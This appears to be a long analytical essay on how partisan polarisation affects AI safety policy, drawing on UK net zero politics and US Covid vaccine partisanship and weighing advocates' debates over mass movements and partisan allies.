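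The agreement began to weaken in 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government relaxed several targets after a surge in energy prices. In October 2025 the party's new leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if the Conservatives won a majority at the next election. May called this a catastrophic mistake. The Conservatives were then losing voters to Reform UK, a populist party to their right that also opposes net zero.

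The Conservative argument is about cost. Bradley, in *The Wages of Climate Hysteria*, reprints a speech by Claire Coutinho, who was Sunak's energy secretary and has since turned against net zero. She said that Britain had the highest industrial electricity prices in the world, and that factories were closing as a result while imports from countries that burn coal replaced their output. If so, Britain would lose jobs and global emissions would rise. She also objected that Labour was willing to pay up to £117 for offshore wind when gas power cost £55 without taxes. Her concern about imports is reasonable, because Britain's targets count only emissions within the country. The price comparison is less fair, because excluding carbon taxes treats the emissions as free. In *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, Ward (2025) of the Grantham Research Institute, a climate policy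 center in London, disputes the party's case.

The earlier unanimity may have contributed to the break. In 2019 the Commons approved the net zero target after about 90 minutes of debate and without a recorded vote. Politicians who had never had to justify the costs to voters could abandon the target fairly easily when those costs rose.

The Conservatives have since made opposition to net zero a matter of party discipline. According to *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (Barber, 2026), an article on a left-wing news site, Badenoch vowed in July 2026 to keep out former members of Parliament and would-be candidates who support net zero. Republicans who agreed with Inglis risked losing a primary, but under this policy a Conservative could lose the chance to stand at all.

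UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion by the Conservative Andrew Bowie, scheduled for September 2, to repeal the act. The party dropped it the night before. Heylings wondered whether the Conservatives had changed their minds, but she also gave a procedural explanation, which was that such motions are for backbenchers and Bowie had just become his party's energy spokesman.

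By November 2026 the Labour government was retreating on climate policy too. The Irish Times' *Cop out?* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, had approved a North Sea gas field and that his chancellor had cut about £3 billion from the energy department to pay for defense. Ministers were also expected to lower the requirement that 80% of new cars be electric by 2030. Labour had condemned Sunak for a milder retreat in 2023.

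The environment's lower priority among voters explains Labour's change better than party competition does. In 2019, more Britons named the environment as a top issue in YouGov polling than named the economy. In November 2026, only 17% named the environment, while 54% named the economy. Voters can still support net zero but let a government neglect it because other issues matter more to them.

The Climate Change Act remained in force in late 2026. A party that wins the next general election, due by 2029, could repeal it with a simple majority in the Commons, since British law has no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold. While the Act is in force, ministers who weaken the rules on electric cars must by law make up the lost emission cuts elsewhere.

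## Covid-19 vaccines and trust in science

Republican leaders could probably have limited their voters' doubts about climate change by speaking up, but few tried. Donald Trump did try with Covid-19 vaccines. His administration had paid to develop them, and after leaving office he recommended them to his voters. This makes the vaccines an unusually good test of whether a leader can reverse a partisan split. The same years also show how such a split affects trust in experts.

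### Two vaccines against cancer

Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, compared two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses that cause cancer. In the 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that all children get the vaccine against hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer. State health officials added it to the shots required for school. There was no political controversy, and about 90% of children got it.

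The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, had a much rougher start. Its manufacturer, Merck, sought a fast review that covered only girls and women, and won approval in 2006. The company then paid for a national campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. Dozens of states considered a requirement, and all but one rejected it. By 2013 only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had received all the doses.

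Merck looked for allies on both the left and the right. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, recount that it hired Women in Government, a group they describe as known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. Religious conservatives objected. Merck also donated to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered schools to require the HPV vaccine. Reporters discovered the donations, and the legislature overturned his order before anyone was vaccinated under it.

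Parents might have agreed about the HPV vaccine if they had first heard about it from a pediatrician. *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?*, by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, reports an experiment in which balanced scientific information drove people with opposing values further apart. But they all gave a lot of weight to public health experts, and tended to agree when they had the same impression of what the experts thought.

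The gap between the two vaccination rates overstates the effect of the political fight. School requirements raise vaccination on their own, and most states had them for hepatitis B but not for HPV. A vaccine for 11-year-old girls was also likely to cause more unease than one for babies. Requirements could be added quietly only because state health boards already had the legal power to add vaccines to the list. No American agency has a comparable power to require tests of AI models, so a legislature would have to debate the issue at least once.

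### A split within months

Americans mostly agreed about Covid at first. In March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings, according to *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). By the fall, only about half of Republicans supported travel restrictions, well below the share of Democrats. *The health costs of losing political representation* summarizes a study of 15 million smartphones that found less physical distancing in Republican counties.

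In May 2020 Trump's administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to develop and manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. The first two won authorization that December, after an election campaign in which some of the most vocal doubters were Democrats. Kamala Harris said in a debate that she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it, but not on Trump's word alone. Baxter-King and colleagues asked people that October whether they would take a free, safe and effective vaccine. Telling them that Trump endorsed it lowered the share who said they would probably take it by nine percentage points. Willingness to take it fell among Democrats and rose among strong Republicans.

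*How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination* (Anchorage Daily News, 2020) describes five surveys, run between April and December 2020, which found that intentions to get vaccinated were volatile and shifted as leaders disagreed. If Trump had won the election, Democrats might have been the more reluctant party. But Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and took over the vaccination campaign. By October 2021, 91% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had gotten a shot.

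### Deaths among Republicans and Democrats

The split over vaccines probably caused deaths. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio from 2018 to 2021 to 2017 voter records. They used the years before the pandemic to estimate expected deaths in each party, age group and county, then counted the deaths above that estimate.

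From March 2020 to March 2021, deaths were about 19% above the expected level among both Republicans and Democrats. From April 2021, when all adults in both states could get vaccinated, deaths were 25.8% above the expected level for Republicans and 18.1% for Democrats. The widely quoted finding that the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans comes from these figures. The gap was larger in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated, and almost disappeared in counties with the highest vaccination rates.

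Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone died of. Republicans may have differed from Democrats in health, insurance or other ways that mattered more once the Delta variant arrived. The gap between the parties came mostly from Ohio, and in Florida it was small and usually not statistically significant. Democrats aged 65 to 74 had a higher excess death rate than Republicans of that age, which is hard to explain by vaccination alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) notes that the study left out voters without a party and that the two states are not neatly comparable to the rest of the country.

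The size of the gap also depends on the method. In a 2022 working paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the same researchers estimated that the excess death rate after vaccines became available was 153% higher for Republicans. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, a study of counties, found a large difference even before most people could get a vaccine. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning ones. Both findings could be right, since Democrats in a Republican county share its rules and infections. The timing in the individual records still makes vaccination the most likely reason for the later gap, though the exact number deserves little confidence.

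### Whether Trump could bring Republicans back

In 2021 unvaccinated Republicans trusted Trump's advice on the vaccine more than their own doctor's. In a survey that August and September by Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, 40% had a great deal of confidence in his advice, 23% in their doctor's and 11% in the scientific community's. Several groups of researchers therefore tested whether endorsements from Trump or other Republicans could change minds:

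| Test | Audience | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter-King and colleagues, October 2020 | All adults | Trump endorses a future vaccine | Intentions down 9 points overall, but up among strong Republicans |
| Pink and colleagues, 2021 | Unvaccinated Republicans | Republican politicians endorse the vaccine | Intentions 5.7% higher than with a neutral message |
| Baxter-King and colleagues, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | Biden endorses the vaccine | Intentions down 10 points |
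| Larsen and colleagues, October 2021 | Counties with low vaccination | Advertisement with Trump's recommendation | About 103 more vaccinations per county, with wide uncertainty |
| Baxter-King and colleagues, fall 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | Facts about a winter surge and the booster | Intentions up 8 points, about equally in both parties |

In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink and colleagues (2021) also showed some participants an endorsement by Democrats. Vaccination intentions were 7.0% higher among those who saw the Republican endorsement than among those who saw the Democratic one. Compared with the neutral message, the Democratic endorsement barely lowered people's own intentions, but it made them less likely to encourage others to get vaccinated. The Republican endorsement seemed to work by changing what participants thought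 Republican politicians wanted them to do. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021), a smaller experiment with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, found that those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to say yes, rather than no, to getting it.

Larsen and colleagues measured people's behavior as well as what they said. They made a 27-second video, mostly from Fox News interviews, in which Trump says he would recommend the vaccine to "a lot of people that don't want to get it". They then ran it as a YouTube advertisement in 1,014 counties, randomly selected from those where fewer than half the residents had been vaccinated. The campaign cost just under $100,000 and reached six million people. Official records then showed about 103 more first doses in the average county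 than the researchers would otherwise have expected, or 104,000 in total, at a cost of about $1 each. A Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated spent $24 for each additional vaccination.

The result is promising but uncertain. If the advertisement had done nothing, chance would have produced an increase this large about one time in ten. At the low end of the researchers' 90% confidence range, each vaccination cost $59. When they gave larger counties more weight, the effect was no longer significant even by their lenient standard. Their estimate that the campaign prevented 839 deaths assumes that everyone who got a first dose completed the course. They did not test a comparison advertisement without Trump, so a good video with an ordinary doctor might have done as well.

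The increase came mainly from counties where Trump had won less than 69% of the vote in 2016. His recommendation seems to have had little effect in the counties where he was most popular. Larsen and colleagues suggest that neighbors in very conservative places may have discouraged people from following his advice.

Endorsements did worse in other experiments. In spring 2021 Baxter-King and colleagues tested eight endorsers, including Trump, on people who were still unvaccinated. On average, none of the endorsements clearly helped, and those by Biden and Barack Obama reduced intentions to get vaccinated by about ten points. Another trial that April, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. It suggests that opinions had hardened by then, and that the later advertisement succeeded because its video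 was well made and reached a large audience.

Plain information did better in Baxter-King and colleagues' experiments. When people learned which mask policy the CDC recommended in June 2021, support for it rose by six points in both parties. Some factual messages had no effect, but none clearly divided the parties. The experiments measured only survey answers, and nobody checked whether the people who said they would get a booster got one. In the seven-country Covid experiment, proposals from experts also did well across party lines.

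### Boos for boosters, and a change of policy

Trump's own audiences were harder to persuade. Some of the crowd booed when he recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, and an audience in Dallas booed that December when he said he had gotten a booster. He had done little to publicize the vaccine since leaving the White House, and the boos gave him a reason not to do more, so he never fully tested his influence.

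After Trump returned to office, he gave control of vaccine policy to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., one of the best-known critics of vaccines, who became health secretary in February 2025. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, saying that conflicts of interest had damaged public confidence and that a new committee would restore it. In August his department wound down 22 projects to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the most widely used Covid shots. A few weeks later Trump, who had by then moved closer to the people who booed him, wondered publicly whether Operation Warp Speed had been as brilliant as many people said.

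In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby, leaving the decision to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative. Kahan had used this vaccine as his example of a quiet success. Keeping it out of the legislatures had protected it for about three decades, but that protection relied on a committee that one appointed official could replace. An office that tests AI models would face the same danger if the president could fire its leaders at will.

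Doubts about Covid vaccines seem to have spread to childhood ones. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 40% of Americans said it was extremely important for parents to have their children vaccinated, down from 58% in 2019. Among Republicans the share fell from 52% to 26%, while among Democrats it hardly changed. *Vaccine communication*, a review of the research, says vaccination has become a distinctly politicized issue in the United States in recent years. Most parents still vaccinate, but the share of kindergartners with the measles vaccine fell from about 95% before the pandemic to 92.5% in the 2024–25 school year. Measles spreads so easily that a drop of a few points can allow outbreaks, especially where unvaccinated families live close together.

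### Confidence in scientists

Republicans trusted scientists less than Democrats did even before the pandemic. In 2019, 43% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in scientists, according to SouthGATV's *Whether you trust scientists may depend on your political party, survey says*. The gap then widened. In April 2020, about 85% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. In October 2025, 65% did, compared with 90% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026). Pew has found a similar gap in every survey since 2021.

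Measuring from April 2020 makes the decline in confidence in scientists look worse than it was, because confidence was unusually high early in the pandemic, when people were frightened and hoped scientists would help. Among all adults, it was 76% in 2016, 87% in April 2020, 73% in 2023 and 77% in late 2025. Pew Research Center's figures for strong confidence in medical scientists show the same pattern. That share rose from 24% in 2016 to 43% in April 2020, and was 29% in October 2025. The country as a whole therefore trusted scientists about as much as it had a decade earlier, but that trust had become much more partisan.

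Some of the change had little to do with Covid policy. *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites research suggesting that the decline was part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. That doesn't explain why the decline was concentrated among Republicans. The party in power doesn't seem to explain it either. After Trump replaced Biden, Republicans became more confident than Democrats in the government's ability to regulate AI, but nine months into his second term the partisan gap in confidence in scientists was as wide as before. Republican confidence in scientists was also about the same as in 2024 (66%), so there was no sign that Kennedy's changes had restored trust by then.

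### How experts damaged their own standing

Many critics blame the experts. Early in 2020, federal health officials told the public that masks would not protect them, partly because hospitals were running short, and reversed the advice in April. In June more than a thousand health professionals signed a letter that supported protests against racism but not protests against stay-at-home orders. In March 2021 the director of the CDC said that vaccinated people do not carry the virus, but within months vaccinated people were catching and spreading the Delta variant.

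These mistakes probably did reduce trust somewhat, but they can't fully explain the gap between the parties, because Democrats heard the same bad advice about masks and kept their confidence in scientists. The letter about protests is a better explanation, because it gave conservatives evidence that health experts applied their rules according to their own politics. Democrats are also far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to play an active part in policy, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024).

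In October 2020 *Nature*, one of the most prestigious scientific journals, endorsed Biden for president and criticized Trump's handling of the pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, measured how the endorsement affected that trust. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed half of a sample of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half an announcement about the journal's new design.

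Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the gap that otherwise separated them from Biden supporters. Zhang also offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, while Delta was spreading fast. In the control group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

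Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, though by much less (0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations). Biden supporters hardly changed their views of the journal or of scientists, and the endorsement did not noticeably improve anyone's opinion of Biden. When the study came out, *Nature* argued in an editorial that it should still endorse candidates when the occasion demands it. A journal may reasonably think it has a duty to speak whether or not it persuades anyone.

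Zhang measured the effect of telling people about *Nature*'s endorsement, which most Americans probably never heard of. Participants answered only once, so the effect may have faded within days. Unlike most individual researchers, *Nature* is also famous enough to represent science as a whole. But the effect was two to three times larger among Trump supporters who had not expected an endorsement than among those who were sure there had been one. This suggests that organizations with a reputation for neutrality lose the most trust when they endorse a candidate.

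Scientists appear to risk much less credibility by supporting a policy than by supporting a candidate. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who advocated particular policies lost little or no credibility. An AI researcher who testifies for mandatory testing may therefore risk much less than one who campaigns for the bill's sponsor. Zhang did not test whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticizing Trump without endorsing Biden. Researchers do roughly the same when they publicly contradict Trump's claim that the danger from AI is a hoax.

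## Whether safety advocates should accept partisan allies

Groups that campaign for AI laws need politicians' help, and since 2025 they have argued about how closely to work with them. Most people in this argument agree about the danger from advanced AI but disagree about how voters and officials react when a party takes up a cause.

### The fear of losing one party

The main argument for keeping a distance from both parties is that a strong federal law would probably need support from both, since neither is likely to have the required 60 Senate votes alone. If opposition to safety measures became part of Republican identity, Democrats could win repeated elections and still fail to pass such a law. Dangerous systems might also appear while a Republican was president, and a president hostile to safety measures could leave even existing rules unenforced.

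Gun control is a common example of an issue that became partisan. Until the late 1970s, officials and experts treated it mostly as crime prevention. In 1977, members of the National Rifle Association replaced leaders who cared mainly about hunting and marksmanship with ones who wanted to fight for gun rights. Gun control gradually became a test of party loyalty, and some states tightened their laws while others loosened them.

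But the gun control example also shows that partisan opposition need not rule out legislation. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators joined the Democrats to pass a modest gun law. Still, it took a massacre to get that law, and it left out much of what gun control groups wanted. This should worry AI safety advocates who think a worldwide pause is necessary more than those who would settle for audits and incident reports.

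Advocates also can't keep the parties from dividing just by staying neutral, since Trump attacked even the technology executives' warning as a Democratic one.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht advised funders to avoid popular campaigns on AI safety altogether. He expected such a movement to lose control of its demands.

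Leicht argues that people support AI regulation mostly for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI, so a movement that wants to be large has to draw on fears about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Useful safety policies also change with the technology. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Experts can drop an outdated demand, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths, but nobody can see the risk of an AI catastrophe going down. Without such a measure, Leicht thinks, the people who joined for other reasons will steer the movement toward whatever is easiest to explain.

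He cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with different motives behind one demand. In his view, it could not transfer their support to another issue. That was true of UKIP, the party that had pushed for the referendum, but its former leader, Nigel Farage, later won over many of the same voters with Reform UK, which campaigns against immigration and net zero. A movement's supporters can evidently move on to new demands, at least ones that suit them.

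The events of 2026 partly support Leicht's argument. Data centers became a far more prominent issue than testing, and Humans First added visa restrictions to its platform. But the group also asked for government approval of powerful models, which is not a crude proposal and is close to what many safety researchers want.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes a reply from Alex McCoy, who then ran Humans First's outreach to the left. He argued that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that whichever organized groups show up will shape the result. If he is right, advocates who stay out of popular politics lose their chance to influence cruder demands without preventing those demands from winning. This is a good reply to Leicht's advice, but it doesn't show that his prediction is wrong.

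Leicht also worries about support that looks manufactured. He thinks senators voted down the moratorium on state AI laws partly because the opposition seemed genuine. The votes of 5,000 protesters matter little to a legislator, but the protest may show what many other people think. It is weaker evidence of that if a foundation paid to organize it. Opponents do accuse the movement of this. According to Transformer, Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicize AI risks as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money". The accusation is less convincing when people vote, as dozens of communities did on data centers in November.

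A movement also has to answer for its most extreme members. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, said radicals can help moderates by drawing attention to a subject, but violence can discredit everyone. Her example of radicals helping was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but home insulation got much more attention, and moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht accepts that this can happen when people can tell the moderates from the radicals, but he doubts they could in AI safety, where both may have the same funders.

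### Opportunism, sincerity and money

In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025), Leicht criticized AI policy groups that had begun to present their proposals as ways to beat China or put America first. He argued that Republican officials could see why the language had changed, so the groups lost their standing as neutral experts and gained little. To make an alliance with one party convincing, a group has to give something up, usually the other party's trust. He noted that Republicans might well lose the midterms, as they did, and that these groups would then need the Democrats.

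He made an exception for groups whose aims already fit the party's, such as protecting American workers, so an organization of committed conservatives would qualify. He also acknowledged that his argument is weaker if AI soon begins to improve itself very rapidly, because the later harms might then have little time to matter. Some safety advocates expect this, so they could accept his account of how politicians behave and still side with whoever is in power.

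*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a related argument about individuals. Its example is a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. The essay concludes that safety organizations should not endorse candidates, except perhaps over AI itself.

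That exception may be a mistake. *Nature* endorsed Biden partly over the pandemic, a subject on which it had expertise, and still lost the trust of Trump supporters who heard about it. Readers also disputed the broader argument in the comments below the essay. One pointed out that the software activist Richard Stallman posts about dozens of subjects without making anyone doubt his concern about the climate. Another thought that avoiding the left had done harm, because people who feared AI had gone to work for AI companies instead of opposing them. The essayist replied that the left mostly regarded AI as a scam. That reply, from July 2026, looks weaker now because Sanders proposed banning superintelligence two months later.

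Leicht makes a newer argument about money in *The Flood*. He expected employees of AI companies to become very rich as the companies went public, and many of them to spend the money on safety. He argues that if it all goes through a few organizations, opponents will have an obvious target to raise money against and may be able to offset it with a much smaller sum. He also says party leaders in Congress have been encouraging members to take no position on AI, because any position might attract advertisements from one side.

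The order of events doesn't fit this account very well, because Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores before Public First defended him. Safety donors might have faced the same opposition even if they had spent nothing.

Leicht argues against putting all the money behind one strategy, because extra money soon stops helping. Money can persuade a politician to take up AI safety and keep to it under pressure, but it rarely wins a difficult election. The 2026 results suggest he is right about elections, since neither network could show that its money had decided many close races. He still takes seriously the case for backing only an alliance of Democrats, unions and child-safety groups, since Democrats are likely to lead on regulating technology and can't easily win without the other two.

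### The case for accepting help

Large reforms often pass with only one party's support. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without a Republican vote, and it survived a 2017 repeal attempt by one vote in the Senate. A party that cares about a cause can also hold hearings and appoint sympathetic officials, while a proposal that both parties mildly like may never come to a vote. State legislation offers some support for accepting partisan allies. California, New York and Illinois, which have laws on catastrophic AI risk, all have Democratic legislatures. A Republican's bill in Utah died after the White House opposed it.

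The health law is a poor model for Congress in 2027, though. It passed the Senate when Democrats and their allies had 60 seats, and they will have 56. It also gave millions of people insurance they would have missed if the law had been repealed, while few voters would notice if Congress repealed a requirement to test AI models.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (late November 2026) that advocates worry too much, because when a politician embraces a popular cause, the politician looks better and the cause looks no worse. He limits this claim to causes as popular and prominent as AI safety has become, "or at least regulating AI companies aggressively". Aggressive regulation is clearly popular. But a politician can satisfy that demand with a law on chatbots, so its popularity is weaker evidence of support for measures against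 catastrophic risk.

The first of Lovely's four examples is that Trump backed down on tariffs under intense partisan criticism. Trump did suspend most of his new tariffs in April 2025, a week after announcing them, but government bond prices were falling sharply at the time, and he said people were getting "yippy". The example may even count against Lovely's hopes for AI, because a pause in development would probably make markets fall. Lovely admits that it would be extremely hard to get Trump to do something Trump thinks will hurt the stock market.

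His second example is Minneapolis, where the administration wound down a large immigration operation in early 2026. Democrats had attacked it fiercely, but pressure also came from some Republicans, who were asking for an investigation after federal agents shot two people dead in January.

Biden's border policy is a better example. Republicans had criticized it for years, and the criticism didn't make him more lenient. In June 2024, an election year, he restricted asylum claims.

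The last example concerns Flock cameras, which read license plates for the police. Lovely says that when Sanders came out against them, many people on the right shared his post with comments like "Bernie sucks, but this is based". Some conservatives will evidently accept an idea from Sanders, but anyone who began to like the cameras because he opposed them had little reason to say so.

The first three examples show presidents retreating from unpopular policies, but not whether a popular cause loses supporters when a politician adopts it. The best evidence on that question is less favorable to Lovely. Hearing of Trump's endorsement made Americans less willing to take a Covid vaccine in 2020, though in the seven-country experiment, sponsorship by the other side reduced support for a plan only slightly. Lovely's claim is probably too strong as a general rule. Nearly two-thirds of Republicans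 supported AI testing in June, so a loss of a few points would still leave a majority, but years of attacks from Republican leaders could reduce support much more.

He also argues that Trump may be the only person who can bring about a pause, and that he will act only if AI becomes a much bigger issue. Many of the people with large enough audiences to make that happen are partisan. Leicht agrees that public attention can push politicians to act, but not about who should create it. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from before the midterms, he predicted that the results would convince members of both parties that they had to do something in 2027.

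Trump's move from the "hoax" posts to the voluntary accord in September 2026 gives the argument only weak support. Public pressure probably helped produce the accord, but officials such as Scott Bessent were also urging safeguards in private, so the accord doesn't show that pressure works better than private advice.

Lovely wants donors to fund groups on the right as well. He thinks few would refuse money from someone who also funds the left, since companies often give to both parties. He makes an exception for donors who have become partisan symbols, such as George Soros or Charles Koch. After Trump's attacks on Anthropic, some Republicans may put the company in that category.

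### Which harms move people to act

The argument over mass movements depends partly on what gets people to act. In a randomized trial published in March 2026, Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act on them. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some behavior as well as intentions.

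People will not always act on the harms that worry them most. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter on opposition to AI, reports that Social Change Lab's research found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern.

The ranking may not hold in the United States. Social Change Lab had also planned an American study, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. The proposal warned that messages that work in an experiment may not bring people out in real life. The news also matters, since participants wrote more about child safety during the week of greatest outrage over sexualized images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Extinction may still move some people despite its low rank.

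Still, the result helps explain why other concerns displaced catastrophic risk in 2026. A campaign that leads with the environment can expect to attract more people, but they will probably want fewer data centers.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is more hopeful. It proposes that campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health to build public demand for regulation in general, which could then cover larger dangers. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, similarly told Transformer that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". The British petition offers some support for this approach, because it asked for AI regulation and not just for less pollution. But the signers gave up nothing by signing, and they didn't have to choose between cheaper electricity and tests for dangerous models.

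Past campaigns suggest that a law can grow beyond the harm that inspired it, though perhaps not very far. Britain's Online Safety Act owed much to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen posts about self-harm on social media. The newsletter reports that in 2026 the government announced it would tighten the act to cover AI chatbots, a real extension but one that still concerns what people see on a screen. An article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes how the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a black man in Detroit misidentified by a facial recognition system, became a rallying point for bans on the technology. The article names San Francisco, but that city passed its ban before the arrest. The bans did not cover other kinds of AI.

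Advocates can talk about extinction without hurting campaigns about immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. They did not test whether campaigns about immediate harms make people less worried about catastrophe.

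### Separate groups with one demand

As a middle course, separate organizations could appeal to each party in its own terms while making the same minimum demands. A conservative group might talk about national security and the family, and a progressive one about corporate power, but both would call for independent tests before a model's release. Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement could include very different groups because they agreed on the goal of slowing and reversing warming. She wasn't sure that people worried about AI could agree on a comparable goal.

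Leicht supports half of this plan. He called for a more varied set of safety groups as early as February 2025, in a post listed in his *Political Strategy* archive. But because nobody yet knows which policy is best, he would rather see these groups fight each other in Congress than unite too soon behind a weakly held belief. This is a good objection to a detailed program, but it is weaker against independent testing, which would be useful under most theories of how AI could go wrong.

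Several groups have tried something like the middle course:

| Group | What it did | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Ran separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates | Most of its winners were Democrats |
| Future of Life Institute | Recruited left and right for a joint statement and a summit | No joint bill from Sanders and Bannon |
| Humans First | Began with organizers from both sides, then became a conservative group | A letter to Trump asking for mandatory testing, which he did not grant |
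| ControlAI, in Britain | Lobbied members of all parties for AI safety measures | Support from over 100 parliamentarians, but a stalled AI bill |

Humans First is the most instructive example. Transformer still gave McCoy's title as "Head of Left Coalition" in April 2026, the same month the group announced that it was for grassroots conservatives. One organization apparently couldn't represent both sides for long. But even as a conservative group, it and Sanders both demanded government approval of powerful models, which is almost the middle course.

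The alliance that defeated the moratorium in 2025 had more success than any of these groups, but it only had to stop something.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Leicht and Sherman disagree about what happens to people who join a campaign over data centers or jobs. Researchers could survey these people when they join, invite a random half to a talk on catastrophic risk, and survey everyone again a year later. If they came to support testing, Sherman's indirect approach would look worthwhile.

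The claim that safety money attracts opposing money can also be tested, because federal filings give the date of each payment. If industry groups tend to enter a race soon after safety groups do, Leicht is right to worry. If industry groups usually enter first, safety donors lose little by spending openly. But the 2026 cycle has only a few contested races to compare, and both sides may be drawn to the same candidates.

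Checking his claim about manufactured support would require an experiment with legislators. Constituents could send them similar letters in favor of a testing law, with a random half mentioning that a safety group had organized the campaign. A pollster could test the asteroid argument by showing people a researcher's warning about AI, with or without her opinions on immigration.

Advocates would still disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, which no survey can settle. Someone who expects it in two years has much less reason to protect a reputation with the party out of power than someone who expects it in twenty. People also disagree about what matters. A union leader who cares about AI mainly because of jobs would not see a law on layoffs as displacement.
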